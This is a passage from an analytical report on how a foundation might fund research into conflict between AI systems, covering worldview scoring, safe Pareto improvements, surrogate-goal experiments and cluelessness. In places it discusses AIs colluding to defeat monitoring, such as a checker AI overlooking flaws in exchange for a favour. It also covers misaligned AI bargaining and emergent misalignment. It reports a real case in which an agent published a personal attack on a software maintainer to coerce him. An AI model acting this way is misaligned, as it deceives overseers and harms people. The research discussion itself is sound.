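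The objection greatly lowers the estimate but doesn't reduce it to zero. Suppose the trustees think there is a 90% chance that capable AIs would avoid catastrophe by themselves. Research can then help only in the other 10% of cases. If they raise the figure to 99%, the research is worth a tenth as much, and no existing evidence distinguishes the two figures. CLR replies that the stakes are so large that making a likely good outcome somewhat likelier is still worth the effort. This reply is sound on a view where the stakes are enormous, but it carries less weight with a trustee who holds the present-generation view, where the stakes can't exceed the eight billion or so people now alive.

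### What the research adds to work on alignment

Even if conflict between AI systems is likely, research on it may duplicate alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what the people overseeing them want. Few people want a catastrophic war. The Center on Long-Term Risk concedes that conflict research would be redundant if successful alignment would prevent every war that people would regret, and failed alignment would leave nobody able to influence what the AIs did.

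Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni argue that alignment may not be enough to prevent conflict between AI systems, and that work to reduce conflict may help even without alignment. An AI that sincerely tries to follow its overseers' wishes might still commit itself to a bargaining position too early, or misunderstand what they want when a disaster has left them unable to correct it. Long discussions with AI advisers might also distort the overseers' own judgment. If alignment fails, developers may still have some influence over the AI's behavior, because its basic dispositions could form early in training, before it has learned to behave well merely because it knows it is in training. Avoiding environments that reward spite might therefore produce a misaligned AI that is at least less eager to fight. Preventing extreme suffering would be worth something even after humans had lost control, especially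 to a suffering-focused trustee.

These arguments make the third factor more than zero, but they don't establish its size. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects real disagreements to be about quantities, such as how likely each scenario is and how well particular interventions work compared with alignment. In an earlier appeal to donors, it also argued, more speculatively, that if people ought to act on a compromise between the values of many agents across the universe, then it matters much more that even aligned AIs cooperate well with agents whose values differ from theirs (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2023). This argument would raise a trustee's estimate only if the trustee accepted that premise.

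Timing affects this factor too. If AI assistants can soon do the conceptual research much faster than people, research done now matters mainly for decisions made before then, or for making the assistants useful. DiGiovanni has found current models mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even with plenty of background material. They do help with some tasks, and he thinks the range of such tasks might grow quickly.

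### From shared facts to different scores

The trustees now put numbers on the chain. All of them are invented, and chosen to be easy to follow.

The trustees agree on a 50% chance that several powerful AI systems will interact, and a 2% chance of serious conflict if they do, which makes the overall chance of serious conflict 1%. They guess that $1 million of research would remove one millionth of that risk, giving it a one in 100 million chance of preventing a serious conflict. They also guess that $1 million of alignment research has a one in 100 million chance of preventing people from permanently losing control of AI. Then they estimate the consequences of each disaster.

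| Consequence | Permanent loss of control over AI | Serious conflict between AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Ends the prospect of a flourishing future | Always | 30% of cases |
| Kills everyone alive at present | 50% of cases | 12.5% of cases |
| Causes extreme suffering on a vast scale | 1% of cases | 10% of cases |

The bottom right-hand figure, multiplied by the 1% chance of conflict, gives the 0.1% chance of extreme suffering in the earlier table of possible futures. The 1% beside it allows for suffering on that scale without conflict, if an uncontrolled AI creates minds able to suffer as a by-product of its work.

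The figures so far involve no moral judgment. Moral judgment enters when we choose which row matters most under each worldview, though a fuller account would count all three rows under each. Under the upside-focused view, the first row matters most. On that row, $1 million of conflict research does 30% as much good as $1 million of alignment research, so conflict research scores 30 if alignment research scores 100.

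The second row is the relevant one for the present-generation view. Spending $1 million on conflict research gives a one in 100 million chance of preventing a conflict that has a one in eight chance of killing eight billion people, so it saves 10 lives on average. The same amount spent on alignment saves 40. If $5,000 spent on malaria prevention saves one life, $1 million saves 200. With global health set at 100, alignment scores 20 and conflict research scores 5.

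The third row applies to the suffering-focused view. In that row, conflict research does ten times as much good as alignment, so it scores 100 and alignment scores 10. The trustees give global health a score of 1 under both long-term views because it helps people now but does comparatively little to change the distant future.

The score for conflict research goes from 5 to 100 between worldviews with no change in the facts. But the low score is less of a moral verdict than it seems, because it depends on a guess about how effective the research is. If $1 million of research removed one part in 50,000 of the risk instead of one part in a million, it would save 200 lives on average and tie with malaria prevention, even for a trustee who gives no weight to future generations and no extra weight to suffering. Some supporters of the present-generation view would distrust a figure of 200 anyway,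 because no trial supports it. That distrust is a legitimate part of a worldview, but the trustees should record it as a discount for weak evidence and not hide it in the probabilities.

The trustees also need to enter the average of their plausible estimates, because an expected value requires it. Suppose they think the research is equally likely to remove one part in ten million of the risk or one part in 100,000. The average is about five parts in a million, which is five times the figure that may look like the natural compromise, one part in a million, ten times the lower estimate and a tenth of the higher. Using the average instead of that compromise would raise conflict research from 5 to about 25 on the present-generation view. It would also put conflict research ahead of alignment on the upside-focused view, unless the trustees averaged their estimates for alignment in the same way,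 as they should. The two speculative causes would then keep their positions relative to each other, and both would rise relative to global health, whose effects are much better known.

### Room for funding

A value per $1 million holds only within a field's room for funding, which is the amount of money it can use before extra money does much less good. For AI conflict research, that amount is small. Announcing an online course on SPIs in summer 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk put the total amount of work on them at about 2.5 full-time staff. If each researcher cost $200,000 a year, an invented figure, that work would cost $500,000 a year, and $10 million would keep it going at its present size for twenty years.

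A foundation that wanted the field to grow could use the same $10 million to pay ten more researchers for five years, making the SPI effort five times as large. This requires ten people who can do the work, and according to the same announcement, newcomers had no established way into the field. The course was an attempt to provide one, with four weeks of readings, exercises and office hours at five to seven hours a week. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) also plans to hire for SPI roles. But giving CLR more money does not necessarily add SPI capacity. When it appealed for $400,000, the posts it listed were for one to three researchers on the personalities of AI models, a conceptual researcher on what it calls strategic readiness, and a community coordinator. None was specifically for SPIs, the agenda that CLR later described as short of capacity.

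The field is wider than SPIs, so 2.5 staff understates its size. The Center on Long-Term Risk also counts tools that let AIs verify each other's intentions, training methods that avoid rewarding spite, and ways of learning human preferences that correct for known bargaining mistakes, such as assuming that whatever one side gains the other must lose. Some of this resembles ordinary machine-learning research, which has many more qualified people. A foundation that includes this work can spend more before running out of good projects, though some of the work might happen without its money.

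In practice returns decline gradually, and the point at which a funder should stop depends on its other options. A suffering-focused trustee whose next best option is alignment, valued at 10, should keep funding conflict research until an extra $1 million there does a tenth as much good as the first. On these figures, an upside-focused trustee has no reason to start, because even the first $1 million would do more good in alignment. To simplify the example, the trustees assume that conflict research does the same good per dollar up to $10 million and that further money does none. They also assume that alignment and global health have constant returns over the whole budget.

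### The inputs of the $100 million example

Since the trustees first wrote down their credences, one of the five has moved 50 percentage points from the present-generation view to the upside-focused view, which shifts the average by 10 points. The average credences are now 50% for the upside-focused view, 40% for the present-generation view and 10% for the suffering-focused view. The table gives every input the trustees will use from here on, and all of them are invented.

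| | Upside-focused view | Present-generation view | Suffering-focused view | Room for funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence | 50% | 40% | 10% | |
| Alignment, value per $1 million | 100 | 20 | 10 | No limit within the budget |
| Conflict research, value per $1 million | 30 | 5 | 100 | $10 million |
| Global health, value per $1 million | 1 | 100 | 1 | No limit within the budget |

The scores compare causes only within a column. On each view, the best use of $1 million among the three causes scores 100, but 100 on one view does not necessarily represent the same amount of good as 100 on another. Whether anyone can compare amounts of good across views is a separate problem, which the trustees will face when they combine the columns.

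Setting each view's best option at 100 can also hide a change in how effective that option is. Suppose the trustees decide that conflict research is only half as effective as they thought. Its score falls from 30 to 15 on the upside-focused view and from 5 to 2.5 on the present-generation view. On the suffering-focused view it stays at 100 because it is still the best option, and the other scores double instead, with alignment going from 10 to 20 and global health from 1 to 2. A trustee who looked only at the conflict research row would conclude that the lower estimate had not affected the suffering-focused view. If the research turned out to be less than a tenth as effective as they first thought, alignment would become the best option on that view as well.

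The $10 million limit matters most under the suffering-focused view, which favors conflict research most strongly. Even a foundation certain of that view would put only $10 million of its $100 million into the field and spend the other $90 million on alignment, its second choice. All the scores also depend on the assumption that conflict research makes conflict less likely, although some of it might have the opposite effect.

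## How research on AI threats could make things worse

An intervention backfires if it worsens the outcome it targets or another important outcome. The trustees scored conflict research on the assumption that $1 million of it removes one millionth of the risk of serious conflict. The same money could instead increase that risk, or reduce it while increasing another, such as the risk that people lose control of AI.

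### Stronger commitments help threateners too

Much of the hope for peace between AI systems depends on commitments that others can check. Suppose researchers develop a reliable way for one AI to inspect another's instructions, and two rival governments adopt it to verify a treaty. One government then uses it to show that its AI will attack automatically unless the other gives up a province. The other government might otherwise have dismissed this as a bluff, but the inspection tool makes the threat believable and therefore more tempting to issue. If the other government still refuses, the AI launches an attack that neither side wanted. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* acknowledges that transparency may make aggressive commitments more credible and more attractive, although it also lets AIs verify cooperative ones.

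The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) wants to speed up cooperative commitments in particular, but it is hard to build a tool that supports only those. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that others can check by watching what happens. One kind is disarmament, a promise not to take certain actions. If both sides give up their worst weapons, a war between them does less damage. But a promise never to back down also rules out an action, so the same tool could support it.

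How much harm a grant adds depends on whether companies and governments would have built the same tools for making binding commitments anyway. They probably would, since trade and treaties both need them. A project that designs a specific peaceful agreement carries less of this risk than one that develops new ways for an AI to bind itself to anything.

### Bargaining too hard or too softly

Another approach is to train AIs to respond better to threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of Bob, who has handed some business decisions to an AI agent. Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market.

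As a made-up example of what can go wrong, suppose leaving the market would cost Bob $150 and bring Alice $150, while the advertisements would cost Bob $200 in lost trade and cost Alice $100. If the agent gives in 60% of the time, Alice gains $50 on average by making the threat (60% of $150, minus 40% of $100), and Bob loses $170 on average (60% of $150, plus 40% of $200).

Suppose the developers train the agent to resist, so that it gives in only 10% of the time. If Alice knows this, she expects to lose $75 by threatening Bob, so she leaves him alone. If she hasn't noticed, or doesn't believe it, she makes the threat and usually carries it out, and Bob's average loss rises to $195.

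Resistance can also spread to situations that involve no extortion. A supplier who says she will stop deliveries unless the price goes up may have a better offer elsewhere. An agent that learned to hold firm from examples of extortion may hold firm against her too, and so demand more in ordinary bargaining. If both sides have had the same training, their demands may become incompatible. For example, two AIs that would each have accepted half of a resource might now both insist on 60%.

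Training the agent to concede has the opposite flaw. An agent that always gives in costs Bob $150 per threat, down from $170, so a test that measured only the harm from each threat would show an improvement. But Alice's gain from making the threat has tripled to $150, which gives other rivals more reason to copy her, and two threats would cost Bob $300.

Making AI systems cooperate more reliably may also make them easier to exploit. In a 2021 paper on the Center on Long-Term Risk's publications list, Stastny and colleagues studied learning agents that disagree about which deal is fair. They developed agents that could follow different standards of fairness in different circumstances, and these cooperated significantly more. Some failures remained, which they attributed to a basic trade-off between cooperating reliably and being hard to exploit.

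### Cooperation at people's expense

Research that makes AIs much better at cooperating benefits people only if the resulting deals take their interests into account. A company might have one AI write software and another check it for hidden flaws. If both are good at finding deals and can trust each other's promises, the checker might agree to overlook the flaws in exchange for a later favour. The people who rely on the check would then lose their protection. Similarly, two AI sellers that have learned to avoid a ruinous price war may also have learned to keep prices high.

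Safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) don't remove this problem, because they benefit the parties to the bargain but not necessarily anyone else. DiGiovanni is not very worried that scheming AIs would sabotage research on SPIs, since SPIs are meant to make every party better off. For the same reason, a misaligned AI could benefit from them.

The risk is still smaller for SPIs than for cooperation skills in general. The SPIs that CLR favours mostly change what happens after talks fail, and people who would have been caught in a war between AIs benefit if it doesn't happen. Projects that teach AIs to reach agreements with each other in every setting are more worrying, especially if developers rely on some AIs to monitor others.

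### Spreading ideas about extortion

Researchers cannot study how to prevent threats without describing them. A paper explaining why some threats succeed could give ideas to a criminal, a government, or an AI trained on it. The general theory is already public, though. Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* appeared in 1960, and the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published Ellsberg's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* in 1968.

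AI systems may not need this research to make threats either. Oesterheld and colleagues used GPT-4, a 2023 model, to write the threat scenarios for their experiments, although they filtered and corrected its output by hand. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, describes a case outside the laboratory. The maintainer of matplotlib, a software library, rejected a contribution from an autonomous AI agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision.

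Most of the extra harm from publication therefore probably comes from details, such as a tested list of what makes a particular kind of model give in. Researchers can withhold those and still publish their conclusions. CLR already plans to keep its benchmark of how well AIs reason about SPIs internal by default, because giving it to AI companies as a training target might advance AI's general reasoning abilities. DiGiovanni suggests that companies could put good material about SPIs into their training data. If that would make models more peaceful, writing about extortion could presumably influence them too.

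### How SPIs are meant to avoid the bargaining problem

CLR is interested in SPIs largely because of the dilemma between bargaining too hard and bargaining too softly. An SPI reduces the damage done when bargaining fails without changing either side's demands. Single combat, which DiGiovanni lists as a historical precedent with important differences, shows the basic idea. Two armies each send out one champion and accept the result, so the dispute still has a winner but far fewer people die.

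A surrogate goal is the best-developed example. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann coined the term in a blog post in 2017. In the advertising case, Bob gives his agent an additional goal, so that it cares about Alice burning $100 of her own money exactly as much as it cares about her spending $100 on advertisements against him. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. The agent gives in as often as before, but when it refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

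The table shows the average results when Alice makes a threat, using the invented figures. In the last row, she threatens to burn the money.

| Bob's agent | How often it gives in | Alice's average result | Bob's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 60% | +$50 | −$170 |
| Trained to resist | 10% | −$75 | −$195 |
| Trained to concede | 100% | +$150 | −$150 |
| Given a surrogate goal | 60% | +$50 | −$90 |

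The surrogate goal improves Bob's average result by $80 without costing Alice anything, and he would still benefit if the 60% figure were somewhat different. If the agent gives in with probability *p*, Alice's average result is 150*p* − 100(1 − *p*) dollars whichever threat she makes. Bob's average loss is 150*p* + 200(1 − *p*) dollars if she threatens him with advertisements, and 150*p* dollars if she threatens to burn money. The surrogate goal therefore saves Bob 200(1 − *p*) dollars on average, so he gains unless the agent always gives in. He doesn't have to work out how his agent should bargain, which is where the other kinds of training can go wrong.

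Oesterheld and Conitzer generalised this in 2022. Their definition covers people who delegate a game to representatives, such as AI agents, without knowing how the representatives will play. In DiGiovanni's restatement, the people may give the representatives a modified game, Γˢ, in place of the true game, Γ. Let Π be any way the representatives might play whatever game they receive. Γˢ is an SPI if, for every Π that meets a few mild assumptions, each person does at least as well, by their true payoffs, when the representatives play Γˢ as when they play Γ. The definition uses no probabilities, because the condition must hold for every permitted Π. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give two typical assumptions, which are that representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other representatives do, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in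 their labels.

The definition allows a party to break even, as Alice does in the table. Because she gains nothing by switching, she might keep threatening Bob with advertisements. Bob could fix this by making his agent slightly more sensitive to the new threat, so that burning $95 affects it as much as $100 of advertising. Alice's average gain then rises from $50 to $52, which gives her a reason to switch. She also has to believe that the agent really cares about the burnt money, so surrogate goals need the same kind of credibility that can make threats more dangerous.

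### When would each side agree to an SPI?

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) makes everyone better off if everyone adopts it, but each party still has to want to join. The 2024 result by DiGiovanni and colleagues uses three assumptions to ensure that each party would, since joining could disadvantage a party in two ways.

One danger is that a rival that joins a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) will raise its demands because it has less to fear from conflict. Because the parties commit independently, neither can demand more in response to the other's decision to join. They can also verify each other's commitments in detail, so each can refuse the SPI to a rival that is exploiting it.

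The other danger is that a rival refuses the SPI and bargains harder against anyone who has accepted it. The reason for assuming that nobody expects this is that a party can offer a milder outcome only to rivals who do not bargain harder. A rival that bargained harder would lose the offer, which was its reason for bargaining harder.

DiGiovanni names two weaknesses in this reasoning. A rival might base its demands on a crude signal, such as whether the other side uses SPIs at all, and demand more from everyone who does. Also, one of the procedures in the 2024 paper makes the offer unconditionally, which invites exploitation. He thinks this looks simple to fix but wants to confirm the fix formally.

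### How SPIs could fail

The incentive to raise demands resembles the way insurance can make people careless. Once Alice can only threaten to burn money, refusing her does Bob no harm, so he may be tempted to let his agent refuse 80% of the time. Alice then loses $50 on average by threatening to burn money, and she does better to go back to the advertisements if the agent still gives in to those 60% of the time.

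CLR has two candidate tests for ruling out such behaviour. Participation independence requires an AI to make the same demands it would have made if its rival had not joined the SPI. Foreknowledge independence requires it to make the same demands it would have made if it had known beforehand that the rival would not join. Suppose an AI demands 60% whether or not its rival joins, but would have demanded only 50% if it had expected a refusal. It passes the first test but fails the second. If the rival does refuse, the AI enters a real conflict with a higher demand than it would otherwise have made, so the SPI has made things worse.

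According to DiGiovanni, some researchers in the field consider the second test important, though the exact argument for it is less clear. Passing it may also require more deliberate planning during AI development. Oesterheld notes that people who expect their AIs to have surrogate goals in twenty years might make many decisions differently in the meantime. It would be a mistake for a funder to pay less attention to preventing conflict because they count on SPIs to make it harmless.

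AIs could also disagree over which SPI to use. Two AIs on the brink of war might both prefer to simulate the war and accept the result. But one may insist on a simulation that favours its missiles, and the other on one that favours its defences. Either simulation would be better for both than fighting, but they could still go to war because they can't agree on which to use.

The 2024 result partly solves this by having each AI accept a set of fallback outcomes instead of a single favourite. The set leaves out any outcome that the rival would like better than the AI's complete surrender, so the rival gains nothing by forcing a breakdown. The AIs can then agree on an outcome even if their favourites differ. Finding an SPI may also be difficult in practice. In some settings, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found efficient methods for deciding whether one exists, but in others the problem is NP-hard,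 so no known method solves every large case quickly.

Finally, a commitment may rule out SPIs. A safety rule could do this by accident, as in the earlier example of developers who forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. The order of commitments can also rule them out, because surrogate goals arguably work only if an AI adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments. An AI that already cares about the burnt money has a reason to keep its demands moderate, but one that sets its demands first and adds the goal later loses nothing by demanding more. DiGiovanni adds that SPIs might be harder to arrange when one side moves first. Warning AI companies against hasty commitments could therefore backfire if it leads them to postpone the commitments that an SPI needs.

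### Training that changes more than the fault

An SPI that works in theory still has to work in an actual AI, and training a model to correct one bargaining fault may change how it behaves elsewhere. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists a 2026 *Nature* paper by Betley and colleagues titled *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. With surrogate goals, an agent that has learned to care about burnt money might waste Bob's resources campaigning against artists who burn banknotes as a protest.

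Oesterheld and colleagues tested for such side effects in the first experiments on surrogate goals in language models. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. In one scenario, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory or it will spread damaging rumours about him. In the other version, it threatens to burn its own money. Each scenario also had a pointless threat, such as spending money baking pineapple pizzas. The researchers sampled 20 answers per threat and checked whether a model with the surrogate goal gave in to the burning threat as often as the original model gave in to the ordinary one.

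The study compared three main methods. The simplest was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one. Another was fine-tuning, or further training on example answers. The third split the task into separate steps. The model first decided whether a scenario contained a threat to burn money, then rewrote any such threat as an ordinary one, and finally answered the rewritten version without seeing anything about surrogate goals.

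Fine-tuning and the three-step method worked about equally well, and both were far better than the simple prompt. Their side effects differed more. The researchers tested 1,216 further scenarios in which the model could prevent money from burning although nobody had made a threat. By their rough estimate, the three-step method changed behaviour there by at most 1–5%, depending on the model, and fine-tuning changed it by about 9%. The simple prompt changed it by a bit over 5% when the model reasoned step by step and by more than 10% when it did not, which they thought would be unacceptable in most circumstances.

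Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. With the simple prompt, Claude 3 Opus did much worse on some of these tests, apparently because it refused more questions, but GPT-4's performance did not change.

These results favour methods that don't modify the model, but they come from a narrow setting. The models were old, and the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 also refused the rewriting step so often that the three-step method produced answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Some of the starting behaviour was also artificial. In early trials, some models tended never to give in, and even strong ones often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so the researchers added instructions to change this before testing the surrogate goal.

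Each threat in the scenarios also had an obvious counterpart, and the agent could only give in or refuse. A real threat might harm a third party. The target might also answer negative advertisements with positive ones, and it is unclear what the matching response to burnt money would be. The experiments show that a surrogate goal can work in simple cases with few side effects, but they give little evidence about how a capable agent with such a goal would behave in a long negotiation.

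### CLR's tests of rash commitments

In 2026, CLR began to test whether current models make mistakes that could rule out SPIs. In the general design DiGiovanni describes, testers place a model in a bargaining situation and check whether it makes or recommends a commitment, including one the user asks for, that could rule out an SPI. They also check whether the model suggests an SPI when one would clearly help, whether it understands written explanations of SPIs, and whether it gathers relevant information before a high-stakes decision when it has the time and tools.

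The plan starts with simple conversations, moves on to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to subagents, and ends with more realistic simulations such as Welfare Diplomacy, a variant of the board game Diplomacy. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) adds a workflow and a rough standard for which failures are unambiguously bad. The standard is important because refusing an SPI can be reasonable, and a test that counted every refusal as a failure could push models towards deals they should reject.

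In its summer update, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) announced that it had posted a brief report on its first tests of how willing models are to make commitments that unwisely lock out SPIs. The update doesn't include a failure rate, which a funder should look for. The case for correcting models is much stronger if they make such commitments in one high-stakes prompt out of five than if they do so in one out of a thousand. DiGiovanni thought it plausible that clear failures would appear in only a small fraction of such prompts. If the tests are less informative than CLR hopes, it plans to shift effort towards theory and preparing to use AI research assistants.

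### Which kinds of research carry the most risk

The field's main kinds of research differ in how they could do harm and in what limits the harm.

| Kind of research | How it could backfire | What limits the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Gives threateners ideas or better commitment tools; encourages trust in an SPI with an undiscovered flaw | No AI changes until someone applies the theory; researchers can withhold details |
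| Evaluations | A company trains against the test and changes other behaviour; results reveal how to exploit a model | Tests of narrow, clear mistakes; private test material |
| Training changes | The AI bargains too hard or too softly, colludes with other AIs or changes in unrelated ways | Tests for side effects before release; methods that leave the model unchanged |
| Advice to AI companies | One mistaken rule affects many systems; companies delay useful commitments | Cheap, reversible advice that keeps options open |

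Theory and evaluations carry the least direct risk because they don't change deployed systems. The main exception is theory about new ways to make binding commitments, since nobody can withdraw it once it is public. Evaluations become riskier when a company uses the results for training. DiGiovanni warns that interventions to prevent lock-out could have large negative effects elsewhere. This is one reason CLR concentrates on narrow failures and avoids judging models' overall bargaining style.

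Changes to how AIs are trained carry the most risk once companies use them in real products, because they directly affect the AI's behaviour and could cause any of the bargaining problems above. An experiment on a model that never leaves the laboratory carries little of this risk. The risk from advice depends on its content. Telling developers to train their AIs never to give in could do great harm, whereas asking them to allow an exception for surrogate goals in a rule against value changes has little downside and is easy to reverse.

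CLR seems to have moved towards the safer end of this range. In February 2026, it held a workshop on proposals for how AI companies could make SPIs more likely. CLR reports that outside participants stressed the need for more conceptual work and for tests of clearly bad behaviour. Both are central to the agenda that followed in April, and CLR plans to advise companies only to keep SPIs possible where this takes little effort.

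However, a foundation can't avoid the risk entirely by paying only for theory and tests. Most of the benefit also comes when a company changes how its systems behave, so research that nobody applies is safe mainly because it has little effect. A grant for training methods could reserve part of its budget for side-effect tests, like the 1,216 scenarios Oesterheld and colleagues used, and require the results before any company adopts the method. A grant for theory needs a different safeguard, such as an independent reader who decides before publication whether any details would help a threatener more than a potential victim.

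## Deciding when the research might help or harm

Safeguards make a grant less likely to backfire, but some risk always remains, so the trustees need a way to decide about grants that might do harm. They face sign uncertainty, meaning they don't know whether an intervention's overall effect is good or bad. Some of this uncertainty is about facts, such as whether a tool for checking commitments will mostly support treaties or threats. The rest is about values, because the same effects can be a net gain on one moral view and a net loss on another.

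### The same facts, different signs

Grants for conflict research would probably attract some people who would otherwise have worked on alignment, because both fields need researchers who reason well about advanced AI and worry about it. On the trustees' figures, giving up $1 million of alignment work loses 100 points on the upside-focused view, 20 on the present-generation view and 10 on the suffering-focused view. The table subtracts these losses from the scores for conflict research.

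| Alignment work lost per $1 million of conflict research | Upside-focused view | Present-generation view | Suffering-focused view |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 5 | 100 |
| $200,000 | 10 | 1 | 98 |
| $600,000 | −30 | −7 | 94 |

In the last row, the grant makes serious conflict less likely and permanent loss of control more likely. Trustees can agree on all the facts in that row and still disagree about the grant. On the suffering-focused view, it is a good trade because a conflict is more likely than a loss of control to cause extreme suffering. On the upside-focused view, it is a bad one because a loss of control is more likely than a conflict to end the prospect of a flourishing future. The grant starts to do more harm than good on the upside-focused view once each $1 million of conflict research takes $300,000 of work away from alignment. On the suffering-focused view, that threshold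 is $10 million.

Cooperation between AIs at people's expense would divide the trustees in the same way. If two AIs avoided a war through a deal that left people out, a suffering-focused trustee could be relieved that nobody carried out a threat, while the other trustees would consider the outcome a disaster.

The right response depends on the source of the doubt. If a grant does more harm than good on every moral view, no rule can justify it. If it does more good than harm on some views but not on others, more evidence may not help, and the trustees have to decide how much weight to give each view. If nobody can tell whether it does more good than harm even on a single view, the trustees need a rule for acting without a reliable probability.

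### A single probability for every view

Research that makes conflict more likely is bad on all three views. Suppose conflict research has a chance *q* of making conflict less likely and otherwise makes it more likely. The trustees assume that success does 1.5 times as much good as the scores in their original table, and that failure does harm equal to those scores. On average, each score is then multiplied by 1.5*q* − (1 − *q*), or 2.5*q* − 1. At *q* = 80% the multiplier is 1, so the original scores already allow for a 20% chance of harm.

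| *q* | Multiplier | Upside-focused view | Present-generation view | Suffering-focused view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 30 | 5 | 100 |
| 66% | 0.65 | 19.5 | 3.25 | 65 |
| 44% | 0.1 | 3 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | −0.25 | −7.5 | −1.25 | −25 |

If *q* is below 40%, the research does harm on every view, and the trustees can reject it without discussing ethics. Above 40%, the decision depends on what else the money could do. A suffering-focused worldview bucket, a part of the budget spent by that view's standards alone, would fund conflict research if *q* were above 44%, the point at which its score matches the 10 points for alignment. Nash bargaining, which divides the money to balance the gains on all three views, gives the field nothing below about 66%, because it also counts what the money could have done on the other two views. Trustees who put *q* at 55% would fund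 the field if they used worldview buckets but not if they used Nash bargaining.

The 44% threshold lets the bucket pay for research that is more likely than not to backfire, because success is assumed to do 1.5 times as much good as failure does harm. If the two were equal and the scores at *q* = 80% stayed the same, the threshold would be 53%. The comparison also treats the 10 points for alignment as certain, although alignment research can backfire too. If the trustees multiplied the alignment score by 2.5*q* − 1 as well, conflict research would stay ahead until *q* fell almost to 40%.

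### When no single number seems right

Plain expected value requires one figure for *q*. A trustee who says 60% might admit that she could as easily have said 45% or 75%, and a different guess could reverse the decision. One reply is that she has to choose anyway, so she should settle on a number and follow it. Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, allows that this reply may be correct, but explores the alternative of imprecise probabilities, which represent a belief by a range instead of one number.

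Suppose the evidence allows any value of *q* from 35% to 85%. On the suffering-focused view, conflict research then scores between −12.5 and 112.5, so whether it beats alignment, which scores 10, depends on *q*. On the upside-focused view it scores at most 34, against 100 for alignment, and on the present-generation view it scores at most 6, against 100 for global health. Uncertainty about *q* therefore affects the choice only on the suffering-focused view, which gives the field its strongest claim to money.

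Whether the range includes 44% matters more than whether it includes 40%. If the range were 50% to 85%, conflict research would beat alignment throughout, because its lowest suffering-focused score would be 25. If the range were 20% to 42%, conflict research would lose to alignment throughout, although it might still do some good.

When the range does include 44%, the trustees need a rule for choosing, and Greaves sets out three candidates:

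- On the liberal rule, an option is permissible unless some other option does better at every probability in the range. A suffering-focused trustee may then fund either conflict research or alignment.
- On the restrictive rule, an option is permissible only if no other option does better at any probability in the range. This rules out both.
- On the supervaluational rule, it is indeterminate whether either option is permissible.

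Only the liberal rule permits any option, and it permits both, so the trustees can choose between them on other grounds, such as alignment scoring higher than conflict research on the other two views. Under this rule, the field can therefore lose its funding if the range for *q* is wide enough, even if nobody thinks the research is harmful on balance.

### Cluelessness and unawareness

Some uncertainty about consequences shouldn't affect a decision. Greaves gives the example of helping an old lady across the road, which might set off events that lead to a murderous dictator a century from now. Not helping her might do the same, and each story about one choice has an equally plausible counterpart about the other. A person should give both stories the same probability, so they cancel out when comparing the choices. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness.

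Complex cluelessness arises when a donor has real reasons to expect better long-run effects from each option and no clear way to weigh them. For example, bed nets prevent children from dying of malaria, which affects population size, and there are serious arguments that a larger population is good and that it is bad. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so a donor has no reason to treat them as exactly balanced. Conflict research raises the same difficulty, since its tools could serve peacemakers or threateners. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a reply to Greaves, argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than she thinks. If that is right, the problem affects every item in the trustees' budget, including malaria prevention.

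*Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) goes further. Unawareness means that some possible consequences have never occurred to us and that we can picture others only vaguely. A funder who knows she is unaware can't average over the outcomes, because she doesn't have a full list of them and can't put precise values on those she has. DiGiovanni replaces each strategy's expected value with a range that covers every reasonable way of filling in the gaps, and argues that for any two strategies these ranges are too wide to show which is better.

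A year later, in a piece also called *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026), he restated the argument as three premises:

1. To prefer one action to another for impartial reasons, we need grounds to expect that a much better informed version of ourselves would calculate a higher expected value for it.
2. If we understand the consequences too vaguely, we have no such grounds.
3. When we count consequences for everyone, everywhere and at all times, we do understand them too vaguely.

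It follows that nobody has an impartial reason to prefer any action to any other. The argument also applies to DiGiovanni's own work on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). He thinks people can still be guided by honesty, compassion and other values that don't depend on total consequences, so he doesn't conclude that nothing matters.

Critics reply that if we don't know whether the unknown consequences are good or bad overall, we should expect them to cancel out. DiGiovanni answers that each new consideration we discover should change our beliefs about those we haven't found yet, so we have no reason to expect an exact balance. Others object that we also understand ordinary decisions only vaguely, yet manage to make them. He accepts that everyday choices are usually safe, since we understand the mechanisms involved and have a record of success. He thinks an impartial funder has neither advantage,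 because such funders have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their earlier conclusions. *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* (2026) argues that the first premise is about the verdict of a better informed evaluator, and that we can sometimes reach that verdict indirectly.

The argument's practical importance depends largely on where a trustee thinks it fails. DiGiovanni suggests that if she rejects the first premise because she thinks she can set aside effects she can't judge, she should arguably favour near-term causes. If she thinks she can form a best guess about all the consequences, she should include strange and speculative considerations in it. If she thinks the argument fails only for cautious measures, such as saving money until the situation is clearer, she should choose those over more popular projects.

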